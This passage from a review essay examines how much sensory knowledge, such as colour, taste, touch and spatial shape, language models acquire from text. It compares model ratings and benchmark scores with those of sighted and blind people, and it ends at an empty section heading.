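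| Word | True angle | Angle in the model | Hue found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0° | 120° | green |
| yellow | 60° | 180° | cyan |
| green | 120° | 240° | blue |
| cyan | 180° | 300° | magenta |
| blue | 240° | 0° | red |
| magenta | 300° | 60° | yellow |

Adding 120 degrees to every hue's angle leaves the difference between any two hues unchanged. Red and yellow are still 60 degrees apart, and red and cyan are still 180 degrees apart. Representational similarity analysis would therefore give a model with this rotated colour circle a perfect correlation of 1, even though its "red" sits where green should be. Reversing the direction of the circle also preserves every distance, so the six turns and their mirror images make 12 arrangements with the same distances.

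Real colour words are less evenly spaced than those in this example, which makes them easier to match to colours. Adding "orange" at 30 degrees crowds the words on one side, so only two of the 12 arrangements still fit the named hues: the true one and a mirror image that swaps red with yellow, green with magenta and cyan with blue. Adding "violet" at 270 degrees rules out the mirror image too, because it would need a named hue at 150 degrees and there is none. In principle, someone could therefore match a model's colour words to actual colours from the gaps between them alone. In practice, that takes a much sharper pattern than the one Abdou and colleagues found.

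Text also links colours to other things, such as red to blood and green to grass. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that people strongly associate red with hot and blue with cold, and that many people blind from birth have very similar associations. Rotating the colour circle would therefore change which colours are linked to hot and cold. However, these links are also made of words, so "red as blood" connects "red" to the world only if "blood" is already connected to it, which is Harnad's dictionary problem again.

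Labelled examples solve the problem more directly, and very few should be needed. Labelling one hue as red reduces the 12 possible arrangements to two, which are mirror images of each other. A second label identifies the correct one, unless it is for the hue directly opposite red, which has the same position in both.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this experimentally with rotated worlds in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. Their colours were 367 RGB codes, each giving the amounts of red, green and blue light as numbers from 0 to 255. A prompt contained about 60 codes with their names: the six primary and secondary colours, and the rest from a single region, such as shades of red. The model then had to name a colour from outside that region, such as navy blue. In the rotated version, they rotated all the codes around an axis, so that each name had a new code but the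 relations among colours stayed the same. In the random version, they shuffled the names. As in their grid worlds, memorised answers don't help after a rotation, but a model that uses the relations among colours should fail only on the random version.

These are GPT-3's results, along with its results for compass directions. In the compass task, the model was given examples of, say, north, east and northeast and had to name south, west and southwest.

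| GPT-3's answers | True | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, first answer correct | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours, any of three answers correct | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Directions, first answer correct | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Directions, any of three answers correct | 60% | 61% | 9% |

Rotation made almost no difference, as Patel and Pavlick had hoped. GPT-3's mistakes were also sensible, such as "wine" for dark red. On average, its answers were 96 units from the right colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random. The largest GPT-2 model, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, named only 10% of the true colours correctly.

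The colour scores should be read with caution because the marking was lenient. An answer of "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", so a model could score by finding the labelled code with the nearest numbers and copying its name, which would work just as well after a rotation. Patel and Pavlick say that stricter marking lowered the scores without changing the pattern, but they accept that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for this task. The prompt also included 60 labelled colours, far more than the two that an ideal reasoner with a perfect colour circle would need. Copying a nearby label explains the result for directions less easily, since the prompt never contained the word "south".

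### From colour to taste

The structure is much easier to see in later models. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of two stimuli from 0 to 1. The models received only written descriptions. Colours, for example, were given as web hex codes, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt included three pairs already rated by people, and the researchers averaged ten ratings from each model for every new pair.

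| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Marjieh and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a better model might extract more. GPT-4's score for consonants looks low but is about as high as it could be, because people agree with one another only moderately about consonants (0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch).

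The three domains with the highest correlations are also the easiest to write as numbers: frequencies, decibels and colour codes. A model can do fairly well on these by comparing the numbers, for example by treating 72 as closer to 73 than to 74. Comparing numbers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 and the other models, like people, rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, even though many other pairs of notes are closer in frequency. But the models could have learned how octaves relate to frequencies from books on music theory. Flavours such as salt and quinine have no comparable numbers, and their correlations were much lower.

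When Marjieh and colleagues mapped GPT-4's ratings of colour similarity, placing similar colours close together, the colours formed the familiar colour wheel. To show the match, they had to rotate a standard wheel until it lined up with the map, because similarities alone do not determine the circle's orientation.

They also checked whether training on images had helped GPT-4. Its correlation for colour was 0.15 higher than the average of the two older models, but the gains were similar for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14), where images should hardly help. They concluded that better training on text was the more likely cause. That's reasonable, though the three models differ in too many ways for a matched comparison.

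In a separate colour-naming experiment, GPT-4's answers depended on the language of the prompt. Russian has two everyday words for what English calls "blue", *siniy* for darker shades and *goluboy* for lighter ones. Given the same 330 colour codes in Russian, GPT-4 split the blues in two as Russian speakers do, but put the boundary in a different place. *Siniy* was its main choice for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. In English it overused "turquoise", choosing it for 46 colours where people chose it for 15.

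### Which things have which colour

Larger models have also mostly overcome the problem with bananas. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, a kind of salamander, and that modern models generally give the colours that sighted people would give. People also reliably associate abstract words with some colours more than others. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), report that language models can estimate these associations as well as those for concrete words.

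Training on images doesn't guarantee that a model gets even the easy cases right. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, used the board of a game in which players match words to a grid of 480 colours. They asked 325 people to pick the best colour for words from a list of 100, and gave the same words to 162 CLIP-type models. For each model, they computed the cosine similarity between the word's vector and each colour patch's vector, and took the most similar patch as the answer.

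The models did well on "banana", "blood", "pumpkin" and "pig". But their most common choice for "apple", "toad", "rage" and "axolotl" was the same blue cell near the middle of the board. Some models also chose that cell for numbers, words like "the" and made-up words such as "Glimborp", so it seems to be their default when a word has no strong link to any colour. Other mistakes were more specific, such as green for wheat and pink for rubies. Models trained on carefully filtered collections of images and captions tended to make fewer bad errors than those trained on large unfiltered ones.

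The study included no text-only model, so it can't show whether images help. Still, GPT-4 can give an axolotl's colour in words, while a large group of models trained on pictures mostly cannot pick it out. GPT-4 is far larger and has processed much more text, and an encyclopaedia article on axolotls may teach a model more about their colour than a few captioned photographs. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, a review by Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), also describes colour as a weak point of models that learn from images. Models trained to classify pictures often fail to learn colour for the task, and when they do retain it, their judgments of similarity differ systematically from people's.

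People's colour associations don't all come from sight, either. Most of the players in the Hues and Cues study spoke Spanish, and they overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor". Real tractors are more often red or green, but a popular Spanish song is about a yellow one.

### What blind people know about appearance

People who have been blind from birth are the closest human parallel to a text-only model. They know, for instance, that red is more like orange than like blue, although John Locke thought that no explanation could teach them about colour.

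In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The correlation between which animals the two groups put together was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, but blind people's piles showed no such groups.

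This result is hard to explain if blind people learn by remembering descriptions. Colour is by far the easiest of the three properties to put into words, as the sighted group's labels for their piles confirmed, so the two groups should have agreed on it most. Kim and colleagues propose that blind people mostly infer what animals look like from what kind of animal they are and where they live. Knowing that an animal is a bird lets someone infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is pink. Reporting bias may also contribute, since people can leave a property unmentioned even when it is easy to name. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) similarly argue, in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that sighted people's language is of little help in learning the typical colours of animals.

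In a reply published the same year, *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that inference may not be necessary. They used word vectors from simple models trained only to predict neighbouring words, and measured how close the animals' names were to each other and to words such as "skin" and "feathers". The results correlated with people's judgments of shape, texture and, more weakly, colour. The vectors also reflected which animals are related, so even someone who relies on inference could have learned those relationships from language.

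Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*. They agreed that language is a key source of knowledge about appearance, but disagreed that people use it by counting words. On every property, blind and sighted people's answers were more similar to each other than to the model's, and the model made mistakes that no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. For colour, the model predicted the blind group's answers better than the sighted group's, as one would expect if the model and blind people both depend on language and language leaves the colours out.

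Whether blind people count or infer matters more for psychology than for the sensory grounding hypothesis, because either way the information reaches them largely through language. A large language model may well do some of both. Hauptman and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking how many colours an object is likely to have. A fairy tale book has many because its maker wanted to please children, and an instruction manual has few. Individual blind people's estimates for 60 objects correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, and GPT-4's correlated at 0.50 with both blind and sighted people's. GPT-4 gave much the same reasons as people did for assigning more colours to the colourful objects, but its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far too high. It is unclear whether GPT-4 reasons about the maker's intentions or has absorbed many descriptions of objects.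 Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, which seems to conflict with Marjieh and colleagues' description of GPT-4 as trained on images too.

Unlike language models, blind people can also touch and hear, as Yang and colleagues point out. Stroking a cat or peeling a banana teaches them something about fur or the shape of fruit that no amount of reading can. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that when asked to convey words by gesture alone, blind people gestured as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, but relatively less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle. High agreement about shape and texture may therefore come partly from touch, which makes it weaker evidence of what text alone can teach.

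Colour is the fairest comparison between language models and blind people, because it can't be felt or heard. Large models seem to have overtaken blind people here. In the work that Hauptman and colleagues review, only half of blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while every sighted participant did. A large language model is trained on far more text than any person has read and retains more of it, so even facts that people rarely write down will have appeared in its training data many times.

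## Human ratings of words by sense and body part

Colour is relatively easy to learn about from text because people have everyday names for colours and use them often. They have fewer names for smells, and they rarely write about how much they experience a flower through their hands. Xu and colleagues tested a much wider range of knowledge by asking four language models to rate thousands of words on the scales people had used for the Glasgow and Lancaster norms.

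The 18 scales fall into three groups. Seven come from the Glasgow norms, and the study labels these non-sensorimotor. The other two groups come from the Lancaster norms, with six scales for the senses and five for parts of the body. For "flower", for example, a model had to rate how exciting people find the word, how easily they can picture a flower, and how much they experience flowers by smelling and by performing an action with the torso. The models rated 5,553 words on the Glasgow scales. Of these words, 4,442 also appear in the Lancaster norms, and the models rated those on the Lancaster scales too.

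GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had also learned from images. Each model rated the words four times, though PaLM 2 returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of them. The models received nearly the same instructions as people, but when asked how far "you" experience a word, they kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how far "human beings" experience it instead.

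### From emotion to action

GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for how good or bad a word is, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports correlations for actions with the foot or leg, which were 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5.

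These numbers are hard to interpret alone because people also disagree with one another, more on some scales than on others. Xu and colleagues therefore correlated the ratings from each model run with those of individual raters, and individual raters' ratings with each other. In the table, a model passes on a scale if there was no statistical evidence that its ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's would.

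| Scales passed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensorimotor | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
| Six senses | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Five body parts | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The totals fall from 57% to 17% to 10%, but only GPT-4 passed on any of the sensory and bodily scales. On sight, touch and actions with the hand or arm, it agreed with individual people better than people agreed with one another. It also passed on taste and on sensations inside the body, which photographs hardly show.

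This standard is fairly lenient. Each person's ratings include quirks, so a model that predicted the average rating would agree with most people better than they agree with each other. The comparison also used only 105 pairs of people for each sense, against 22,730 for each Glasgow scale, and small shortfalls are harder to detect with fewer pairs. If anything, having fewer pairs made the standard easier to meet on the sensory scales, so it can't explain the decline.

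The decline is less regular when models and people are compared on how they relate words to one another. Xu and colleagues ran a representational similarity analysis on each group of scales separately, so a word like "flower" was represented by seven numbers for the non-sensorimotor scales, six for the senses and five for body parts. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people fell mainly on body parts. On average, it was about 0.21 lower there than on the non-sensorimotor scales, but about 0.02 lower for the senses. For the two Google models, it fell about equally on both, by an average of about 0.23 for the senses and 0.22 for body parts.

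The researchers suggest that scores on body parts may be low because people describe their movements less often, or because concepts of action depend more on having a body. The way of asking could also matter, since human raters saw a picture of the five body regions while the models received only a description. Conde, González and colleagues (2025) left these scales out of a similar study, *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, for that reason.

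As a check, Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate objects for grasping. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The grasping norms cover only objects, which may make them easier to match, but GPT-4 clearly had information about what hands do with things.

### Whether images explain GPT-4's lead

Without a text-only twin of GPT-4 to compare it with, Xu and colleagues looked at which scales had improved since GPT-3.5. If images had helped, the gains should be largest on sight and on scales related to it. The analysis has three steps:

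1. Use the human ratings to calculate how strongly each scale correlates with the sight scale, ignoring the sign. The result is 0.69 for imageability (how easily a mental picture comes to mind), 0.62 for concreteness and almost zero for taste and the torso. For sight itself it is 1.
2. For each scale, subtract GPT-3.5's correlation with people from GPT-4's. Before subtracting, convert each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which gives more weight to improvements near 1.
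3. Fit a straight line that predicts a scale's gain from its link to sight.

The line explained 70% of the variation in gains among the 18 scales (R² = 0.70). The same analysis of Gemini and PaLM explained 26%. The table shows the OpenAI models' results on seven scales, ordered from most to least closely related to sight, with gains calculated from the published correlations.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in z |
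|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Exciting or calming | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Feeling of control | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

Images are only one possible cause of this clear pattern. Another is that GPT-3.5 had far more room to improve on sight and imageability than on how good or bad a word is. It also had little room to improve on the other two emotion scales. Its correlations there were only 0.64 and 0.62, but it already agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another.

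GPT-3.5's low imageability score also seems to reflect trouble with the task more than a lack of images. It rated concreteness fairly well, and people's ratings on the two scales are almost interchangeable. If GPT-3.5 had reused its concreteness ratings for imageability, it would probably have scored around 0.65 instead of 0.26. About 40% of the largest gain in the table can therefore be explained without images.

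Eighteen scales is also a small sample, and closely related ones such as imageability and concreteness hardly count as separate evidence. The result also depends on the choice of measure. In the comparison with individual people, taste improved most from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though it is the scale least related to sight. GPT-3.5 fell short on taste by 2.79 standard deviations, its largest shortfall on any of the 18 scales, and GPT-4 fell short by 0.05.

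In the earlier version of the study, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing sight with other scales. The pattern was strongest for sight and weakened as the reference scale became less visual. This does not explain why GPT-3.5 was so weak on the scales related to sight, and better training on text could have fixed that weakness as well as images could.

Results from other models further weaken the case that training on images helps. GPT-3.5, trained only on text, came closer to human agreement than Gemini on all six senses, including sight. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, an open text-only model released later, performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this as support for their main finding, because DeepSeek-V3 is also relatively weak on the senses and the body. But if a text-only model can match GPT-4, a model doesn't need images to reach GPT-4's scores.

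### Newer models

Later studies disagree about how large the sensory gap is, and multimodal models don't reliably have a smaller one. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) collected ten ratings per word and sense from four OpenAI models, for 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms. For a human baseline, they repeatedly split each word's raters into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' averages.

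| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 again came close to people on every sense, and the difference was not significant for sight, smell and taste. Its correlation with human ratings of taste was low, but two groups of people agreed with each other no better. Most words have almost no taste, so the ranking depends largely on tiny differences between words like "Tuesday" and "justice", which nobody can rate consistently.

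GPT-4o handles sound and video as well as images, but it did far worse than GPT-4 on the sight ratings. Lee and colleagues conclude that the extra kinds of input brought no clear benefit. Both models accept images, and OpenAI has published little about how else they differ, so this comparison does not test a model with images against one without.

Conde and colleagues tested eight models, most of them small and open. The models matched human ratings less closely for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, and the three that accept images did no better on sight than the others. One of the three, Llama 3.2 11B, shares its language weights with the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, so the two should give the same answers on these ratings.

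Models' ratings still differed from people's in 2026. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected ratings of more than 100,000 words from ten open models on 14 scales, five of them sensory. Average correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.67. The models also had stable idiosyncrasies in how they rated particular words, which accounted for 14% of the variation in the sensory ratings and 5% in ratings of how good or bad a word is. The share was highest, at 34%, for ratings of a word's association with men or women, so these idiosyncrasies were not limited to the senses.

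*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports better results from 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, among them colour, touch, and taste and smell. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.1 below the human standard, and larger models generally did better. This suggests that the best models now come close to people when a question names the kind of experience it is about. It does not show that the gap for body parts has closed, because the study did not use the Lancaster scales.

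### Missing or unused information

Gemma-2-9B, one of the models Conde and colleagues tested, rated "lemon" 0.01 out of 5 for taste, while people rated it 4.45 and GPT-4o rated it 4.49. Gemma has surely been trained on many sentences about sour lemons, so it is unlikely to lack the information. But the question asked to what extent "you" experience the word by tasting, and zero is a defensible answer for a machine.

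Further training can help separate what a model lacks from what it has but does not use. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) made three versions of GPT-4o-mini by fine-tuning it, or training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained one on people's ratings of 2,358 English words on all 11 Lancaster scales, another on ratings of 2,358 Dutch words on the six senses only, and the third on 800 multiple-choice questions about the senses from a test by Yang and colleagues. Each version then rated 1,572 words that were not among the rated training words.

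Training on human ratings greatly increased the model's match with people. In a representational similarity analysis on English words, the match rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training on English ratings, and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ratings. Training on English ratings also raised the match on Dutch words from 0.13 to 0.64. The version trained on Dutch ratings had received no ratings for body parts, but its match on those scales still rose from about 0.1 to about 0.35.

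The gains on new words are the most informative result. After training on English ratings, the model's ratings of these words had a correlation with people's above 0.8 on seven of the 11 scales. The model could not have achieved this just by learning that most words score high on sight and low on taste, because a general rule like that would shift all words together and leave their order on each scale unchanged. To rank new words that well, it must already have had information that distinguishes them. The training probably taught it mainly how to turn this information into a number from 0 to 5.

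This information may not have come from text, because GPT-4o-mini had also learned from images. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about text in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. They collected ratings on the same 11 scales from Mandarin speakers and used simple regression to predict them from purely linguistic word vectors. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. The new ratings also correlated at 0.62, on average, with an earlier set of Chinese ratings of some of the same words. The two averages are based on different sets of words, so the match is partly luck. Still, text evidently contains much of what raters report about their senses.

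The version of GPT-4o-mini trained on multiple-choice questions improved much less. Its correlation for touch rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings, and on five of the 11 scales it did no better than the original model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training task matters, as well as exposure to human judgments. The amount of training may matter too, since this version was trained on 800 examples and the English ratings version on nearly 26,000. The study does not report whether training on ratings improves answers to the multiple-choice questions, as it should if it gave the model a better concept of touch.

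The researchers interpret their results as a reorganisation of the model's representations, because the words on which the original model did best were not the ones on which the English version did best (the correlation was −0.05). But they compared only the models' ratings, not their internal vectors. A model that had only learned a new way of answering could produce the same result.

### What a rating measures

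Ratings depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Lee and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o-mini on the same scale for sight, but the correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.33 in one study and −0.08 in the other. Lee and colleagues repeated the instructions given to people and averaged ten answers, while Wu and colleagues asked the model to answer "as a native speaker of English" and turned off random variation. The studies also used different sets of words. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the gap. When Kriegmair and Wulff averaged several varied answers instead of using the single most likely one, correlations rose for all ten models, but by only 0.03 on average.

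Some differences between model and human ratings come from different interpretations of the question. Lee and colleagues examined 315 words on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed markedly from people. In nearly two thirds of cases, the models gave high ratings to several senses where people concentrated on one or two, usually including sight. For example, people rated "vineyard" as mainly visual, while the models added smell, taste and touch. The models gave "saline" a high rating for taste because it is salty, while people, who mostly know it from hospitals, did not. People rated "wheat" highly for taste and the models did not, probably because people were thinking of bread.

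Other ratings are harder to defend. The models rated "nostril" highly for smell, although people smell through nostrils and seldom smell the nostrils themselves. They also rated "leukemia" lower than people did for sensations inside the body. Few of the raters can have had leukaemia, so most must have relied on imagination or on what others had told them. The gap may therefore not be explained simply by the models never having been ill.

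The sensory grounding hypothesis concerns how a model represents flowers, whereas these ratings predict what people would say about them. Xu and colleagues reply that a model has to use its own representations to make such predictions, but the same is true of any answer a model gives. A person blind from birth could rate "rainbow" at 5 for sight and 0 for every other sense, because they know that people perceive rainbows only by sight. A high rating therefore shows knowledge about an experience, which someone can have without the experience. A low rating may show ignorance, or only an unusual reading of the question. Ratings are therefore better evidence of what text conveys about the senses than of how a model represents a concept.

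Models that can rate sensory words may still use them differently from people. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) compared short stories that people and 19 models wrote from the same 1,000 prompts. They scored each story by looking up its words in the Lancaster and concreteness norms, giving more weight to rarer words. Every model differed significantly from people on at least ten of the 12 scales, though the differences were small. Gemini models used more sensory language than people on most scales, while most models in the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen families used less. For one prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash began with a chipped mug warming the narrator's hands and rain against the window, while Phi 4 began with the narrator's knack for noticing peculiarities in everyday life.

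Training on images does not explain this pattern, because the Llama model that accepts images wrote much like the text-only ones. Skill at rating does not explain it either, because later Gemini models wrote the most sensory prose even though Gemini 1.0 Pro had fallen far short of people on the sensory scales.

Hicke and colleagues also trained probes on the vectors of five smaller models, including BERT and GPT-2, to predict how sensory a human-written story was. The probes explained 30% to 60% of the variation on most of the sensory scales. Since the scores are calculated from the words in each story, a probe can predict them by detecting those words. The vectors therefore seem to distinguish sensory language from other language, whether or not the models use much of it.

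One possible cause is preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people prefer. In a widely used set of nearly 45,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic, the rejected answers contained more language about sight, touch and most kinds of movement than the chosen ones. On scales where this difference was larger, the stories by most of the Llama, Phi and Qwen models also scored further below people's stories. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation across the 12 scales was 0.92. The evidence is indirect, because the pairs come from conversations with an assistant and many developers don't say which preference data they used. For the two Gemini 2.0 models, the correlation was −0.75, so if preference training shaped their style, it probably rewarded something different.

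## Questions about the senses put to matched pairs of models

Ratings test whether a model can predict how people rate a word such as "lemon" on a scale from 0 to 5. Questions with right answers are a stronger test, especially when researchers give them to matched pairs of models. Yang and colleagues tested 30 models, including six matched pairs, and concluded that vision gives no clear advantage and that even the best models fall far short of people. Both conclusions depend heavily on the content of the questions.

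### Is "small" nearer to "little" or to "big"?

The first of their two tasks, SensoryVec, checks whether an adjective's vector is closer to its synonym's than to its antonym's. It has 349 triples, and guessing would score 50%. The triples cover the five senses and sensations inside the body, such as hunger. Colours have no real antonyms, so the researchers used a distant colour instead. For "brown", the synonym is "chestnut" and the distant colour is "blue".

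| Pair (text-only → with vision) | Visual words | Other words | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT → VisualBERT | 70.44 → 65.52 | 74.66 → 62.33 | 72.21 → 64.18 |
| Qwen-7B → Qwen-VL-Chat | 54.68 → 55.17 | 70.55 → 70.55 | 61.32 → 61.60 |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.62 → 58.62 | 69.86 → 69.18 | 63.32 → 63.04 |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 63.55 → 65.02 | 71.92 → 69.18 | 67.05 → 66.76 |
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | 58.62 → 59.61 | 56.16 → 56.85 | 57.59 → 58.45 |

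BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score of any model, and VisualBERT scored 8 points lower. In the other four pairs, vision changed the overall score by less than one point. In all five pairs, scores on visual words rose more, or fell less, than scores on other words, as the gradient claim predicts. But judging by the percentages, there were only 203 visual triples, so the largest gain, 1.47 points, amounts to three triples.

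CLIP, which has no text-only counterpart, scored 75.37% on visual words, the best of any model, but only 65.07% on the other words. This fits the idea that training on images helps with words for things images can show. The result may also reflect CLIP's contrastive training, which penalises the model for matching a photograph of a dry towel to a caption about a wet one, so the model has to separate antonyms. Predicting the next word puts much less pressure on a model to do so.

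Yang and colleagues hoped that images would supply the contrast between antonyms that text blurs. The trouble is that cosine similarity measures overall likeness, and antonyms really are alike in most respects. "Dry", "waterless" and "wet" form one of the triples that nearly every model got wrong. Suppose a model's vectors had just three entries, for being about moisture, for wet against dry, and for common against rare:

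- dry = (3, −1, 2)
- wet = (3, 1, 2)
- waterless = (3, −1, −2)

Each vector has a squared length of 14, so the cosine similarity of "dry" and "wet" is 12/14, or 0.86, and that of "dry" and "waterless" is 6/14, or 0.43. This model would fail the item even though the second entry in its vectors separates wet from dry perfectly. Real models failed in much the same way. They tended to place a word near an antonym that was about as common, such as "sharp" nearer to "blunt" than to "honed", or one that looked similar, such as "sugarless" near "sugary". A probe trained to tell wet words from dry ones would be a fairer test of whether the vectors contain that information.

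The choice of layer probably matters too. In models that predict the next word, the last-layer vector for "small" serves mainly to predict what follows, and similar words follow "small", "little" and "big". BERT instead learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. This difference may explain why BERT beat models with more than sixty times its parameters, and why GPT-2 scored 50.43%, no better than guessing.

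### Fourteen hundred questions

The second task, PerceptualQA, has 1,400 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One question is whether frying or steaming fish is usually louder, and another is how the hue of burgundy differs from red (it is more purplish). The researchers wanted questions that people could answer by imagining the situation but that writers rarely address. Sight has 1,000 questions, in five groups of 200, and hearing, touch, taste and smell have 100 each. None concerns hunger or other sensations inside the body.

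| Pair | Text-only | With vision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA-1.6 | 38.25 | 41.64 | 3.39 |
| Mistral-7B, LLaVA-1.6 | 42.96 | 45.64 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.36 | 51.00 | 1.64 |
| Qwen2-72B, Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.32 | 63.89 | 1.57 |

The average gain is 2.32 points, or about 32 more correct answers out of 1,400. Going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters in the instruction-tuned Qwen2 models added 14.5 points without any images, so vision clearly isn't the main factor in these scores.

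Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models, at 69.04%, compared with 86.00% for people. It had also suggested questions for the test, but the researchers discarded most of them. The human score comes from seven graduate students, who together answered a quarter of the questions twice. The next table breaks the scores down by topic. Its last column shows the average gain from vision across the four pairs, calculated from the published scores.

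| Topic | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average gain from vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named colours | 66.00 | 70.25 | 2.56 |
| Colours of natural things | 88.00 | 75.25 | 3.25 |
| Geometry | 89.00 | 57.00 | 2.19 |
| Symbols | 93.00 | 44.75 | 0.56 |
| Body | 90.00 | 52.75 | 4.81 |
| Hearing | 88.00 | 92.00 | 1.13 |
| Touch | 88.00 | 90.00 | 4.13 |
| Taste | 86.00 | 92.00 | 0.50 |
| Smell | 90.00 | 92.50 | 0.00 |

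Claude beat people on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, although it had none of these senses. Almost all of the overall gap between Claude and people comes from the 600 questions about geometry, symbols and the body. Without them, Claude would have scored 82.2%, people 82.5%, and Qwen-Max, a text-only model, 83.8%.

The three difficult topics mostly test spatial reasoning. The questions include which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, and whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. In one question, a rectangle flips around its left side, and the model has to say where its bottom edge ends up. Claude correctly compared this to a door swinging on its hinge, but concluded that the bottom edge would be at the top. It made this mistake despite knowing what a rectangle looks like. Yang and colleagues also describe the problem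 as a deficiency in spatial reasoning more than a lack of particular visual knowledge.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are much better at manipulating shapes described in words. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) asked models and 100 people to imagine steps such as turning a capital D a quarter turn to the left and attaching a J underneath, then say what the result looked like (an umbrella). People averaged 2.85 out of 5, GPT-5 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. GPT-5 scored only 2.04 when allowed minimal reasoning before answering. This is a different test, so it does not show how these models would do on PerceptualQA, but the results make the large spatial gap of 2024 a poor guide to current models.

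However, better spatial reasoning does not necessarily come from images. Qwen 3 scored 1.58 on the same test and its vision-language counterpart scored 1.99, which was not a significant difference. Singh and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from vision in counting shapes from text.

### Where the small gains fall

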